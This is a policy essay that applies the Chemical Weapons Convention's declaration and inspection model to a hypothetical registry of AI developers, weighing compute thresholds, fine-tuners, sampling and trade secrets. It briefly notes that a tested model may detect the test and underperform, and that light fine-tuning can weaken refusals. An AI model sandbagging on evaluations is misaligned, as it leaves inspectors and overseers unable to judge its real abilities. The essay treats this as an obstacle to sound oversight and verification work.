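Suppose a country required each developer to file one form a year covering all its models. Only compute that the developer itself used would count towards the thresholds, and every registrant would be open to audit.

| Tier | Who registers | What the form contains |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who used more than 10^26 FLOP to train one model last year, or expects to next year | Name and compute range of each such model; planned training runs |
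| General | Anyone who used more than 10^23 FLOP on one model last year | Contact details, number of models, field codes and highest compute range |
| Sensitive field | Anyone who used more than 10^22 FLOP on one model trained mainly on biological sequences, or mainly to find and exploit flaws in software | The same as the general tier, with a separate count of sensitive models |

Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a rule of thumb:

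C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, that the model processes in training. The rule gives these results for three invented developers:

| | Frontier laboratory | Customer service firm | Biology team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Trains a general model from nothing | Adapts an open-weight model to its support chats | Trains a model on protein and DNA sequences |
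| Parameters | 500 billion | 30 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens | 100 trillion | 50 million | 1 trillion |
| Compute used | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Result | Frontier tier | Does not register | Sensitive-field tier |

The customer service firm used about 1/11,000 of the compute set as the general threshold. That is about six hours on one data-centre chip, if the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The developer of the original model used 300,000 times as much compute as the firm, if it trained on 15 trillion tokens.

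Counting only a developer's own compute leaves out nearly all fine-tuners, and that choice matters more here than the exact threshold. If the registry instead counted all the compute behind the finished model, it would include nearly all of them. The firm would be at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and would have to register, as would everyone else who altered the same model, however slightly.

The biology team registers only because its field has a lower threshold, and it could easily have avoided registering. It could have trained a published biology model with 7 billion parameters on another billion tokens. That would have used 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, far below any threshold, and might have produced a better model. It could also have added ordinary text to its data until biological sequences were no longer the main component.

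### How many developers would register

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

A registry of developers would have fewer entries than a list of models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. At the same ratio, a frontier tier of 30 models would include about 11 developers, and a tier of 80 models would include about 29.

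The general tier is harder to estimate. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, 156 of which it counted as notable. It thought the true total this far below the frontier could easily be four times the notable count, or about 620. If the number has doubled since, there are now between 650 and 1,250 such models. At the same ratio of models to developers, they would come from roughly 240 to 450 developers. Smaller developers probably have fewer models each, which would raise the number of developers, but some would have trained nothing that large in the past year, which would lower the number in the tier. Either way, the tier would probably be a small fraction of the size of the OPCW's list of 4,617 declarable OCPFs. The sensitive-field tier would add some biology and cyber developers that these counts do not cover.

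These figures mostly don't count fine-tuned versions separately. Epoch AI, for example, counted the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. Counts of public repositories are far larger. *State of Open Models in 2026*, a review by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, reports that the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. Constellation Research, quoting a report by the hosting website Hugging Face, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate, Qwen gains as many derivatives in under four weeks as there are declarable OCPFs in the world.

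Counting repositories can overstate the number of people who fine-tune models, because one person can upload several and many derivatives are only compressed copies. But public counts also miss the models that companies and individuals fine-tune and never upload, like the customer service firm's.

### Whether compute can replace tonnage

Tonnage thresholds miss production for small attacks, but they suit the main purpose of the industry tiers because a country needs bulk production to build an arsenal. Training compute is less closely related to harm than chemical tonnage is.

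#### Small changes and free copies

The few hours of training that teach a model a shop's returns policy could also be enough to weaken its refusals to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning has spread well beyond large companies. A Hugging Face survey of its own website (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads had risen from 17 to 39 per cent, while industry's share fell from around 70 per cent before 2022 to about 37 per cent in 2025. Many of these individuals and small groups adapt, compress and redistribute other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), one of the studies behind that survey, found that 21 per cent of downloads were of models made by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answers, and 16 per cent were of models made by continuing the original training.

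A developer can train a model once and then supply any number of copies, whereas a plant that has sold 200 tonnes of phosgene must run its reactors again to sell another 200. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive, and it may be impossible to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

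Free copying also undermines a register based on last year's activity. A chemical plant that stops production drops off the list, and its customers gradually use up what it made. A developer that stopped training would also drop off, but its models would work as well as before.

#### Falling compute requirements

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. Barnett gives estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models directly and found a median factor of about ten a year, but individual results ranged from two to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

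Even the lower estimates matter for a fixed threshold. If an ability takes compute C today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, it takes C / g^t after t years. For an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After two years | After three years | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 |
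| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 3 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.7 |

In the middle row, a developer could match today's frontier models after three years without entering even the general tier of the invented registry.

The decline may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023, and both help more at larger scale. If so, small developers gained less than the averages imply.

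OpenAI has published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better methods both reduce loss, so the result does not show how fast compute requirements are falling. But it gives little reason to expect a fixed threshold to last longer than it would have a few years ago.

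### Revising the threshold

One answer is to change the threshold regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel with the power to do this quickly. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the compute threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models. The panel was proposed as part of a pause on large training runs, but it would also work for a register.

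Registration thresholds for AI developers would have to be updated much faster than the chemical treaty's schedules. Governments took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to add the Novichok group to the schedules. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 12-fold if it fell threefold each year, and nearly 180-fold if it fell tenfold each year. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements including the Chemical Weapons Convention, also concluded that an AI agreement might need a structure that can adapt quickly.

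Regulators also have reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also examined a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast.

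A rising threshold keeps the workload stable but no longer corresponds to any particular danger. If the threshold rose fivefold a year, it would be 125 times higher after three years. If compute requirements fell threefold a year over the same period, a model as capable as one at today's threshold would need 27 times less compute, which would put it about 3,400 times below the new threshold. This might be acceptable for a register of the most advanced companies. To keep track of models that could help someone make a weapon, regulators would have to lower the threshold and accept more registrants every year. If one consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett writes, control through compute would probably be infeasible.

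Frequent revisions also take away the predictability that makes tonnage thresholds easy to follow. A chemical company can plan around 200 tonnes for decades, while an AI developer might start a project without knowing whether it would have to register at the end.

### Triggers based on ability

A government could instead require registration when a model passes a test of dangerous ability. This would address the government's concern more directly, and it would apply to a cheap fine-tune as well as an expensive new model. But a developer would have to run the tests to find out whether the rules applied, whereas a plant manager can read last year's output from the accounts. For the customer service firm, testing could easily cost more than the training did. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject dangerous-ability tests as the main trigger because such tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought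 to test for.

A simpler measure of ability would reduce the cost. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this number and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, praised loss as a research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news story on the exchange, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5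 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could manipulate perplexity. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, even though such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think perplexity limits would be useful alongside other measures.

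A register could use a rougher measure than a limit could, because a misclassified developer would have to fill in a form rather than stop a project. But pretraining loss would be of little use for fine-tuners, because their work comes after pretraining.

### Triggers based on use

Registration could also depend on how many people use a model. Downloads are highly concentrated. theCUBE Research found that 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. In August 2026, that share would be about 44,000 repositories. Hugging Face found that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for nearly half of all downloads.

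A download threshold would therefore exempt most small projects but select the wrong models. theCUBE Research reports about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, years-old model that converts text into numbers so that software can search it. Among repositories that state their size, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 per cent. Automated systems also download the same model repeatedly, so download counts are a poor guide to the number of users.

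The number of users makes more sense as a trigger for registration when the concern is influence over the public, as in China's filing system. It would not help regulators find someone planning an attack, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model.

### Duties for the original developer or the host

A registry could avoid listing every fine-tuner by following the Convention's approach to Schedule 3 chemicals, which producers must declare but customers generally do not. The company that trained an open-weight model could register it, test how easily others could alter it for harmful purposes, and publish the results. The registry would then need only a few hundred entries, from developers that already have the staff and equipment for testing.

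The government would lose track of models after their release. The producer of a Schedule 3 chemical loses track of it too, but its customers cannot multiply it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including an IBM model with 146 descendants over five generations. The original developer could try to pass its duties down this chain through its licence, but licences in the study tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, sometimes departing from the original terms. Documentation also tended to get shorter, and about a third of the models had no *model card*, the page that describes a model's uses and risks.

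The original developer may also be in another country. According to Hugging Face, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in the past year. A European government could require Alibaba to register as a condition of doing business in Europe, but registration would not recall weights people had already downloaded. If the duties included liability for whatever strangers did with a model, some developers would stop publishing weights, which would harm the many people who use them for ordinary purposes.

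A hosting website can see derivatives more easily. *The ATOM Report* (2026) used Hugging Face's public data to measure downloads and to see which models others use as a base for fine-tuning. A host could report these figures annually, much as governments report national trade totals, without individual users having to do anything. But the host depends largely on uploaders to state which model they started from. Someone who wanted to hide a derivative could leave this out, use another website or not upload the model at all.

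### Hobbyists, academics and exclusions

Under the hypothetical registry, most hobbyists would never have to register, because they use far too little compute. They would face a burden only if the government also counted the original developer's compute or required a form for every derivative. If each form took an hour, the forms for Qwen derivatives alone would take about 71,000 hours a year to complete, or the work of about 40 full-time employees, in addition to the time officials would spend reading them.

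The government could reduce this work by accepting one form per developer, as it accepts one entry for a chemical site with many products. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 model repositories in 2026, according to theCUBE Research. The government could also exclude compressed copies of models, which resemble blended chemicals more than newly made ones. Excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads would remove 85.6 per cent of repositories by theCUBE Research's count, though Hugging Face had put the share at about half in March. Even if the higher figure is right, about 426,000 repositories would remain, more than 90 times the number of declarable OCPFs.

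The hydrocarbon exclusion is useful because it depends on the product, which a chemist can identify, and not on the producer. Its closest counterpart would be an exclusion for models with a narrow output, such as those that transcribe speech or sort photographs. An exclusion for universities would be simpler to administer, but it could exempt the biology team, which might work at one. An exclusion for small models could also exempt the team, since its model has only 2 billion parameters. Neither exclusion should therefore apply to the sensitive-field tier, so some academics would have to register. A short annual form seems a modest demand on a team that has just organised a training run equal to nearly a year on one chip.

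The government should not copy the rule that makes a refinery count all its hydrocarbons once it synthesises any other organic chemical. If AI rules worked the same way, a university department with hundreds of exempt speech and image models would have to report all of them as soon as one student trained a biology model above the threshold, even though reporting that model alone would be enough.

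## Inspecting a sample of registered developers

An inspector at a chemical plant can check its declaration against its reactors, stock, waste and records. An AI developer would have plenty of records, but little that corresponds to stock or waste.

### What an inspector could check

Compute records are the closest equivalent to a chemical plant's production accounts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could examine at a data centre, including chip identifiers, logs of what the chips have run, records of large training runs and signs of tampering. It also suggests estimating how many operations a data centre has performed from the electricity it receives.

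The invented frontier laboratory declared a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If it used 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would take about 87 days and use about 290 gigawatt-hours. The electricity supplier would have its own record of that, so the laboratory could hardly pretend that the run was a tenth of the size. But if an estimate of computation based on electricity use could be off by 10 per cent, the laboratory could hide another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's notification threshold. Electricity records also do not show whether the chips were training a model or running it for customers.

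*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter method. Inspectors would rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether they got the recorded result, then check that all the declared work added up to the total implied by the power sensors. This resembles a material balance at a chemical plant. The method would need sensors, secure computers that both sides trusted, and solutions to several unsolved technical problems.

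Even a perfect compute balance would not detect copied model weights. If someone removes a tonne of phosgene, the stock is a tonne short, but weights copied to a drive are still on the server. A chip also retains nothing like the residue in a reactor, so if the operator deletes or alters the logs, inspectors normally can't learn anything about last year's work from the chip itself.

Safety test records would show which dangers a developer looked for, when, and whether the results changed its plans. An inspector could check, for example, whether the tests on a model ended before employees started using it. But the records might omit a test that went badly, or describe an earlier version of the model than the one in use. A chemical firm can falsify its records too, but they have to match its equipment and its waste contractor's invoices. Often nobody outside an AI company has a record of its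 safety tests.

Testing the model is the counterpart of taking a chemical sample. It is easier in some ways, because an inspector can test the whole product as often as necessary, but the results are harder to interpret. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, the evidence is as firm as a match in the OPCW's database. A refusal or failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the inspector may have prompted it poorly, the model may have detected the test and underperformed, or a few hours of fine-tuning might bring the ability out.

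The last check is whether the developer protects its weights. Inspectors could see who has access, review the records of copying and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. They could confirm that the weights were well protected on the day of the visit, but they could not rule out an earlier theft.

For now, audits of AI companies depend heavily on what the companies provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. OCPF inspectors also rely heavily on plant staff, but they can look at the reactors themselves.

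### Proposals that borrow from the OPCW

Wasil and colleagues' two 2024 papers are early attempts to apply this experience to AI. *Verification methods* borrows the challenge inspection, which a government could demand at short notice at a suspicious data centre. It also cites the OPCW's routine procedure (a tour, an inspection plan, a physical inspection and a review of records) as a precedent for visits to chip factories. For AI developers, it suggests code reviews and interviews with key staff.

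The other paper, *Governing dual-use technologies*, focuses more on institutions. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW reserves some seats on its Executive Council for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in each region, and suggest that an AI body might give extra weight to leading AI countries. They also say the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry can attract members. They think good technical staff may be more willing to join an organisation that does more than police others.

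Al Ramiah and colleagues propose AI counterparts to the Convention's declarations and inspections. Instead of annual declarations of chemical plants, there would be a global registry of chip supply and declarations of data centres. Major data centres would be audited as chemical plants are inspected, and facilities suspected of exceeding a compute limit would face challenge inspections. Cloud companies would also keep usage logs tied to verified customers. The proposal goes beyond the Convention by letting the authorities disable chips that a company misused, whereas an OPCW inspector has no power to shut down a reactor. Al Ramiah and colleagues are too optimistic about the OPCW's methods, which they write make covert weapons programmes difficult to maintain undetected. Syria kept much of its programme hidden for a decade.

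#### The Uppsala study

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, starts from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. The database belongs to Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, and the study came out of a research event the centre held in April 2026.

In the two-party treaties, the countries inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an international institution in 4.9 per cent (consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms). Treaties with many parties used institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases (consistent with 18 of 38). Institutional inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. All ten clauses that protected satellites and other national surveillance from interference were in two-party treaties.

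The study proposes a new organisation that would resemble the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it involved industry, but would gather its information differently. It would have three layers:

1. A global network would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that developers volunteered.
2. Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a government's request, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
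3. Certain anomalies in compute use would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another.

The data show what negotiators chose but don't measure how well it worked. Fewer than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties used institutional inspectors, so the "strong historical precedent" that Andersson Sundén and colleagues see for them looks overstated. The practical argument for institutional inspectors is better, because countries could not easily coordinate hundreds of inspections of one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

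Putting monitoring first makes sense for large developers, whose training runs use as much power as a town. It would not help with fine-tuners, whose electricity use is too small to distinguish from an office's ordinary consumption. The automatic trigger addresses a weakness in the Convention, under which no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. But governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly and how many false alarms to tolerate, and a government with something to hide might control the grid data that would reveal it.

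Andersson Sundén and colleagues add three cautions about the comparison with arms control. The first is that civilian and military uses are harder to separate for AI. Sarin has no civilian use, they write, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. This overstates the difference, because a cluster is more like a multi-purpose chemical plant than like sarin. Still, an OCPF inspector can check whether a particular substance is present, while an AI inspector would have to judge whether a model's ability is dangerous.

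Staff pay is the second difficulty. Inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also already loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years of service.

Their third caution is that AI abilities change every six to 24 months, so the procedures for inspecting them would need constant revision, whereas the Convention's 1997 inspection rules largely still work.

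### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Another approach is to keep inspectors on site. The Uppsala study describes a precedent from arms control. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first proposed something similar for AI in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies.

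*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes making them a legal requirement. Under this proposal, companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a leading model or using it internally. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the government to be able to block the release or internal use of a dangerous model.

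Resident evaluators could see things that a visitor would miss, such as a cancelled test or a warning that managers ignored. They would also keep their knowledge current, while a yearly visit would leave most of the year uncovered. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often, and they recommend new reviews after major releases and incidents.

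People who spend every day inside a company may come to see things its way, or hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before anyone moves between auditor and company. Evaluators invited by a company are also in a weaker position than bank supervisors, because the company can end the arrangement. A law would solve that, but American policy has so far relied on voluntary steps. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that six AI companies had accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight under a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Amodei wrote that the agreement encouraged steps similar to his own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms more critically: press ahead, project optimism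 and "police yourselves".

### A sample from an invented registry

The three-tier registry described earlier would leave out nearly all fine-tuners. Suppose a country set its thresholds low enough to register 5,000 of them, along with 40 large developers. Suppose also that a visit to a fine-tuner takes eight inspector-days, the OPCW's average for an OCPF in 2024, and a visit to a large developer takes 60 inspector-days (six people for ten days).

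| | 40 large developers | 5,000 fine-tuners |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days to visit everyone once a year | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| Visits a year if 3 per cent are inspected | 1.2 on average | 150 |
| Inspector-days at that rate | 72 | 1,200 |

Visiting all the large developers and 3 per cent of the fine-tuners would take 3,600 inspector-days, more than the 3,043 that the OPCW spent on industry and non-routine missions in 2024. If each inspector spent 150 days a year on visits, the country would need 24 inspectors, or 283 to visit every registered developer.

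Even if all 24 earned $500,000 a year, their salaries would total $12 million. For a registry of this size, the obstacle that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe comes more from public-sector pay scales than from the total cost.

The large developers need full coverage because a sample would be of little use. Drawing one or two of the 40 each year would leave any given company an even chance of going more than 20 years without a visit, and by then it would have replaced its models many times. The companies also differ too much for a clean result at one to be evidence about another. A single violation could matter a great deal. Amodei wrote in November that "the defection of one company" is all it takes to endanger the public. Full coverage is also affordable, since 40 visits cost only twice as much as the 150 to fine-tuners.

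For fine-tuners, the country could weight the draw, as the OPCW does for chemical plants. Suppose that it put 60 per cent of the visits into biology and cyber operations, 30 per cent into other models that the fine-tuner supplies to anyone else, and 10 per cent into models for internal use only:

| Group | Fine-tuners | Visits a year | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
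| Biology and cyber operations | 250 | 90 | 36% | 89% |
| Other models supplied to others | 1,250 | 45 | 3.6% | 17% |
| Other models for internal use | 3,500 | 15 | 0.4% | 2% |

The weights work only if fine-tuners describe themselves honestly. A firm that presented a model for designing pathogens as an internal customer service tool would make a visit 84 times less likely. The few visits to the lowest group are meant to deter such lies, though the chance of a visit is only 0.4 per cent a year. Tips from cloud companies, hosting websites or former employees could raise the chance for a particular firm, as proposals by States Parties were supposed to do under the Convention.

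#### What a visit to a fine-tuner could establish

Two inspectors could learn a lot about an honest fine-tuner in a few days. They could compare its weights with those of published models to check which one it started from, and estimate from its cloud invoices how much computing it had bought. They could also run the same harmful requests on the original and altered models to see whether fine-tuning had weakened the refusals. A firm may have weakened them by accident without testing for it, so the results might be useful to the firm too.

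The inspectors could not establish that the firm had no other models. The customer service adaptation described earlier took about six hours on one chip, and a second, secret adaptation could leave behind only a file on somebody's drive. A chemical plant that made an undeclared product would at least have bought the ingredients, which could leave purchase records for inspectors to check.

A random sample can also help officials estimate how many of the fine-tuners they do not visit have weakened safeguards. If they gave all 5,000 fine-tuners the same chance of selection, visited 150 and found weakened safeguards at 30, they could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that between 14 and 26 per cent of all fine-tuners had weakened safeguards. If none of the 150 did, the share would probably be below 2 per cent. These estimates would help a government decide whether fine-tuners need stricter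 rules, even if inspectors never caught a criminal. Officials could also make them from a weighted draw by correcting for the different odds of selection, but 15 visits to the lowest group would reveal little about its 3,500 firms.

### Judging a finding without a ban

OPCW inspectors know what a serious violation looks like because the Convention defines a chemical weapon and Schedule 1 lists the worst agents. No treaty defines which AI models are forbidden. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA was created after the atomic bombings had made the danger clear, while experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe. An inspector who finds that a model can help a chemist plan a synthesis may therefore be unable to tell whether this is a violation or a useful feature of a legitimate product.

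But inspectors can do useful work without a ban. Most OPCW findings at industrial sites concern incomplete declarations, not weapons. Inspectors could likewise check whether an AI developer had declared its training runs correctly and followed its own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors do this and also judge companies against existing regulations and industry best practice.

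This would expose false statements, though a developer that promised very little would pass easily. Checking that developers follow rules also doesn't show that the rules are good. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could prove that a model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous ability, somebody would still have to show that the limit addressed the danger.

### Trade secrets

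An AI inspector who copied a model's weights would have the developer's whole product, a risk that chemical plant inspections do not carry. A spy on the inspection team could give a rival country years of work. Companies have blocked inspections over smaller risks. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper proposes trial inspections of only the largest data centre clusters.

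Managed access could work quite well for some of the checks. Inspectors could send their test questions to a model on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the team read the most sensitive papers on site, under strict secrecy agreements, and that an AI system summarise material the company cannot share directly. Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors at a data centre might receive enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training was under way, without learning what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the inspection.

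Daley (2026) is less optimistic in *Proving the Negative*, which considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other in advance. He argues that even summary data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, particularly once AI systems combine that data with satellite images and hiring records. A government that feared this would release less data. The other government would then be less sure that the first was complying and would demand more access, which would increase the first government's fears.

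Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that evidence of compliance is separate from other information and the inspected country can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Chemical inspectors already do a simple version of this when they test a sample only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. Such a test misses unlisted chemicals, and an AI test that reported only on agreed dangers would likewise miss any that nobody had listed.

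### People who download a model and never register

A person who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards has no reason to register, and inspectors visit only registered developers. Wasil and colleagues mention a similar problem with larger organisations, which could evade inspection by moving the work to a body that is not registered as an AI developer.

Large hidden projects would still be fairly easy to detect, because they need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many employees, any of whom might talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, assumes that intelligence agencies already know where the large AI data centres are. None of this helps to detect small projects. Baker and colleagues' methods cover only work that occupies thousands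 of chips for months, a limit they chose partly to avoid intruding on everyone else.

Inspecting a sample of registered fine-tuners can reduce carelessness, but it offers almost no protection against malice, because it would miss a person who alters a model on one chip. If the registry is meant to stop anyone from using an altered model in an attack, missing that person defeats its purpose. Supporters of sampling can reply that the OPCW also has no routine way to find a hidden workshop, and that governments still find its inspections worthwhile. This is only partly convincing, because the industry tiers are meant to stop countries from rebuilding arsenals, and inspectors can miss a workshop without defeating that purpose.

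### Whether the United States and China would admit inspectors

Both countries belong to the Convention and accept OPCW inspectors at their commercial chemical plants. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which made this possible in the United States. The Act shows that a major power can open private companies to foreign inspectors when it wants the treaty strongly enough. But the Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad.

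A president could invoke national security much more plausibly for a leading AI laboratory than for a pesticide plant. Few chemical plants contain anything that would shift the balance of power, while both governments regard advanced AI as a strategic asset, and the same data centre may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. The United States also rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues in *Governing dual-use technologies*, the American ambassador argued that a country could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A country could also hide significant AI work in facilities it isn't required to declare.

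Daley thinks an agreement is possible if each country worries more about being surprised than about revealing its own progress. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to agree. He also recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. The gap reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and better instruments alone would not have closed it. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

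The Uppsala data suggest that the OPCW may be the wrong precedent for the United States and China. When a treaty had only two parties, they nearly always inspected each other. Mutual inspections can give each side confidence in what it sees, but they depend on relations between the two. Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022, during the war in Ukraine, and the next year suspended its participation in the treaty that allowed them. An international body might be better able to continue its work during such a dispute, but it could do little to punish either country. The OPCW depends on the UN Security Council for strong measures, and both countries have a veto there.

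So far the two governments have taken smaller steps. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed an incident reporting hotline that the White House had set up with China. A hotline requires no access to laboratories. A country can inspect its own developers without an agreement with a rival, and the European Commission already has the power to demand a model's weights. A country that started with its own developers could find out which checks work before asking another country to accept them.
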